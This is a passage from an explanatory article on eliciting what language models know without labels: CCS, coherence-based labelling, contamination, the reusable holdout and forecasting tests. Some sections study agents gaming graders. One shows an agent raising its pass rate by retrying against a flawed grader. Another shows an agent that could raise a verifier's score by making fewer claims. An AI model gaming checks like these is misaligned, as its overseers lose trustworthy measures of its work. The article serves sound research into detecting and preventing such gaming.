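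Probes trained on the correct answers worked well throughout, so the model's internal values contained the right information. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that CCS finds whatever feature is most prominent. They also tested a method that ignores consistency and looks for the largest differences between the paired texts, and it gave similar answers to CCS. Consistency may therefore have contributed little even when CCS worked.

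*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a repair that groups similar pairs of texts and subtracts each group's average. If the "Banana" and "Shed" texts form separate groups, the subtraction removes the difference between them.

### Training on a broader kind of coherence

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, report much better results from a method called Internal Coherence Maximization. It labels many claims as true or false and looks for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from the others. The score for a set of labels $D$ is

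$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i \log P(y_i\mid x_i,\ \text{all other labels})-I(D)$$

where $y_i$ is the label for claim $x_i$, $I(D)$ is the number of contradictions and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts. Without the penalty for contradictions, the method could score well by labelling everything "true".

The search starts with about eight random labels. It then adds or changes one label at a time, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score rises. Early on, it also keeps some changes that lower the score, so that it doesn't get stuck with poor labels. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels. The table shows accuracy on three tasks.

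| Task | Trained on coherent labels | Trained on supplied labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (answer key) | 67.0% |
| Telling true answers from common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (answer key) | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's label per example) | 53.0% |

The method guessed correctly which of two blog posts a man had written about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for human annotators. But it did no better than chance when the "better" of two poems was defined as the one that mentioned the sun, because that rule was unrelated to what the model had learned about good poems.

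The method's advantage over human labels also depended on the model. According to a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, a reward model (a model that scores replies) built from a small Claude model did better when trained on coherent labels than on human labels. With the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet and 5,000 examples, Wen and colleagues found that human labels worked better on average.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why such training can work. Many sets of labels may fit the few facts that people can verify, so a learner needs another way to choose between them. The most coherent set is the one to which the original model assigns the highest probability. The paper argues that this probability is the best available guide because the model learned from the largest available sample of data. By the same reasoning, a misconception that is common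 in the data could produce labels that are coherent but wrong.

### How well the coherence results hold up

Part of the improvement came from showing the model what the task is, which is much simpler than making its answers coherent. Examples do this even if their labels are wrong. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that a few examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the performance gap between no examples and many correctly labelled ones. Reusing the model's own answers as examples and removing contradictions closed 83% to 100% of the gap. So matching the answer key is fairly easy on these tasks.

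The test on misconceptions also leaked information about the true labels, because its consistency rule required answers to the same question to have the same label whenever their true labels matched. For example, the rule grouped four wrong answers to a question about the largest European city that doesn't host its national government. A model that correctly labeled London as wrong could then use the rule to label Moscow as wrong too.

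Shrivastava and colleagues couldn't reproduce the original results with the published code, although one of Wen's co-authors had done so independently. On the task of choosing between replies, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. Stopping at the peak would have required an answer key to locate it. With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, correct labels raised accuracy by roughly 10 percentage points, while the simpler methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test the original method at that size.

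Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods on tasks closer to those where people lack the answers. In one test, they asked for the factual accuracy of political statements, but most methods picked up the statements' political leaning instead. They also tried training sets in which nearly every example had the same correct label, and sets that mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. No method did reliably well on any of these challenges, and combining methods helped only partly. The researchers used a substitute for Internal Coherence Maximization that needs less compute, so the original method might do better.

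### Satisfying a grader

An agent that trains against an oracle can learn to exploit the oracle's mistakes, even when the oracle is a person. Canavan and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on human feedback made language models more convincing without making them more accurate.

Selection alone can raise an agent's pass rate without making its answers more accurate. Suppose a grader wrongly accepts 20% of incorrect answers, and an agent faces questions it can't answer correctly. With one attempt at each, it passes 20% of the time. If it can try up to ten times until the grader accepts an answer, and the grader's mistakes are independent, its pass rate rises to 89%, even though all its answers are still wrong.

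Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, studied an agent that may have an incentive of this kind. The agent, a language model, designs programs that learn to classify data, and it gives reasons for each design, such as "this feature is important". A verifier tests these claims by experiment. It removes the feature, retrains the program and measures how far accuracy falls. The basic score for $k$ claims is

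$$S=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max(0,\,Q-Q_i)$$

where $Q$ is the program's accuracy and $Q_i$ is its accuracy after the verifier contradicts claim $i$. The verifier acts as an oracle about whether the stated reasons matter to the program, but it doesn't judge whether the program is any good.

An agent can raise this average by saying less. If only four of its eight claims matter, leaving out the other four doubles the score. To find out whether the agent would do this, Lee and colleagues first measured how much the verifier influenced its search for a design, dividing the verifier's average contribution to the agent's reward by the spread in accuracy between designs. In their original system, this ratio was between 0.007 and 0.089 on six datasets. The agent had almost no incentive to cheat, so the absence of cheating there was very weak evidence that it would not.

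They then raised the verifier's weight until the ratio reached 63.7 on one dataset, but the number of claims still didn't fall consistently. When they explained the scoring rule and told the agent to make fewer claims, it made 18% to 35% fewer on four of the six datasets. So the agent could shorten its lists but hadn't discovered that doing so could raise its score. It made at most 38 proposals per run, and the feedback it received didn't mention the number of claims. The working version of the verifier also tested some claims together, so dropping one didn't always raise the score. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the verifier would withstand a longer search.

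### Testing claims before making them

In another experiment, Lee and colleagues let the agent try up to four feature removals before it submitted each design. On four of the six datasets, the agent then made fewer claims and a larger share of them passed, though most of these changes were no larger than the differences between repeated runs. Lee and colleagues also calculated the verifier's score on held-out data, which the agent hadn't used to choose its design. The table shows the three datasets where that score fell substantially. Each cell gives the average score without the trials, then with them.

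| Dataset | Claims per design | Share of tested claims that passed | Score on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | 12.4 → 11.7 | 0.40 → 0.50 | 0.034 → 0.016 |
| Artificial data with mostly useless features | 25.6 → 14.8 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.188 → 0.095 |
| Product descriptions | 17.6 → 12.6 | 0.54 → 0.49 | 0.069 → 0.024 |

On the credit data, the share of claims that passed rose even though the score on held-out data halved. On the other three datasets, the held-out score barely changed.

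These results are preliminary, since Lee and colleagues tested one language model, with three runs per condition. When they ran one configuration twice, the second held-out score ranged from 0.61 to 2.71 times the first across datasets. Only the credit data showed a fall with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. Part of that fall may come from the scoring, because the verifier used different rules for small designs. On the credit data, those rules applied to every winning design with trials and to none without trials.

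### Contaminated and overused data

Researchers use the term *contamination* when held-out answers leak into an agent's training. If an agent has memorised 30% of the answers and gets 60% of the others right, it scores 72% overall.

Contamination can be hard to rule out. Wen and colleagues couldn't inspect the training text of the Llama models they used for the tasks in the table. They argue that contamination is unlikely, partly because the models answered at close to chance level when asked directly. But their method is meant to bring out information that direct questions miss, which could include memorised answers. Shrivastava and colleagues also found that the prompts ended with a stray space, which may have made the direct answers worse. The experiments with Claude 4 Sonnet are better evidence, because Wen and colleagues say the examples were definitely not in its pretraining text.

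Developers can also make a held-out set unreliable without showing the agent any answers, because the scores carry information about the answers. Suppose 1,000 programs guess at random on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The best will score about 55% by luck. If a developer sees all the scores, reverses the answers of every program that scored below 50%, and takes a majority vote on each question, the vote will be right on about 79% of those questions but only 50% of new ones.

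In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a remedy called the *reusable holdout*. The developer can access the held-out data only through a program, which compares each candidate's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two are close, the program reports only the training score. If they differ by more than a threshold, it reports the held-out score with random noise added. The program also adds noise to the threshold, so the developer can't learn much from which score it reports.

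In the example, each guessing program would score about 50% on both sets, so the developer would usually get only the training scores. A vote built from those scores would reach about 79% on the training data but only 50% on the held-out data, and the program would report the difference. Each such report uses up part of a fixed allowance, and when the allowance runs out, the developer needs new data. The method does not address contamination.

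Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that information from after the forecast date can leak into a test in many ways, even if the test asks only about events that happened after the agent's training ended. For instance, a web search restricted to older articles may return one that its publisher has since updated. The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. Suppose an evaluator in 2026 collects questions that already have known answers, including whether a certain minister will resign before 2030. The answer is almost certainly yes, because "no" can't normally be settled until 2030.

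Paleka and colleagues also doubt that success on these tests reliably carries over to real forecasting. A single election could settle dozens of the questions, so one lucky guess could look like broad skill.

### Using a check the training left out

A consistency check can become informative again if it tests relations that were not used in training. CCS trains its probe only on opposite answers to the same question, so a checker could test the probe on combined statements. "A and B" should be true exactly when A and B are both true. A probe that had learned to detect a random word would break this rule about half the time, since its three answers would be like three coin tosses.

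A probe that reported Alice's opinions could still pass if those opinions were consistent. Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to persist in more sophisticated methods. Representing the beliefs of many different groups helps a language model predict what people write, and those beliefs may satisfy any relation a checker thinks of.

A second oracle helps to the extent that its errors are independent of the first one's. In the earlier example, the grader accepted wrong answers on 89% of the questions the agent couldn't answer. A second grader with the same error rate but independent mistakes would accept only 20% of those answers. A grader built on a similar model might accept far more, because language models often share errors. Lee and colleagues also recommend reporting how strongly a verifier influenced the agent's search, and counting claims separately from the score so that an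 agent can't raise its score unnoticed by making fewer claims.

The safest test of agreement with data uses outcomes that nobody knew when the agent made its predictions. In forecasting, the evaluator records the agent's probabilities before the events and later scores every question, including those that take longest to settle. The outcomes can't leak, but the evaluator may have to wait months or years for them. If developers use the results to improve the agent, they will need new outcomes to test the next version.
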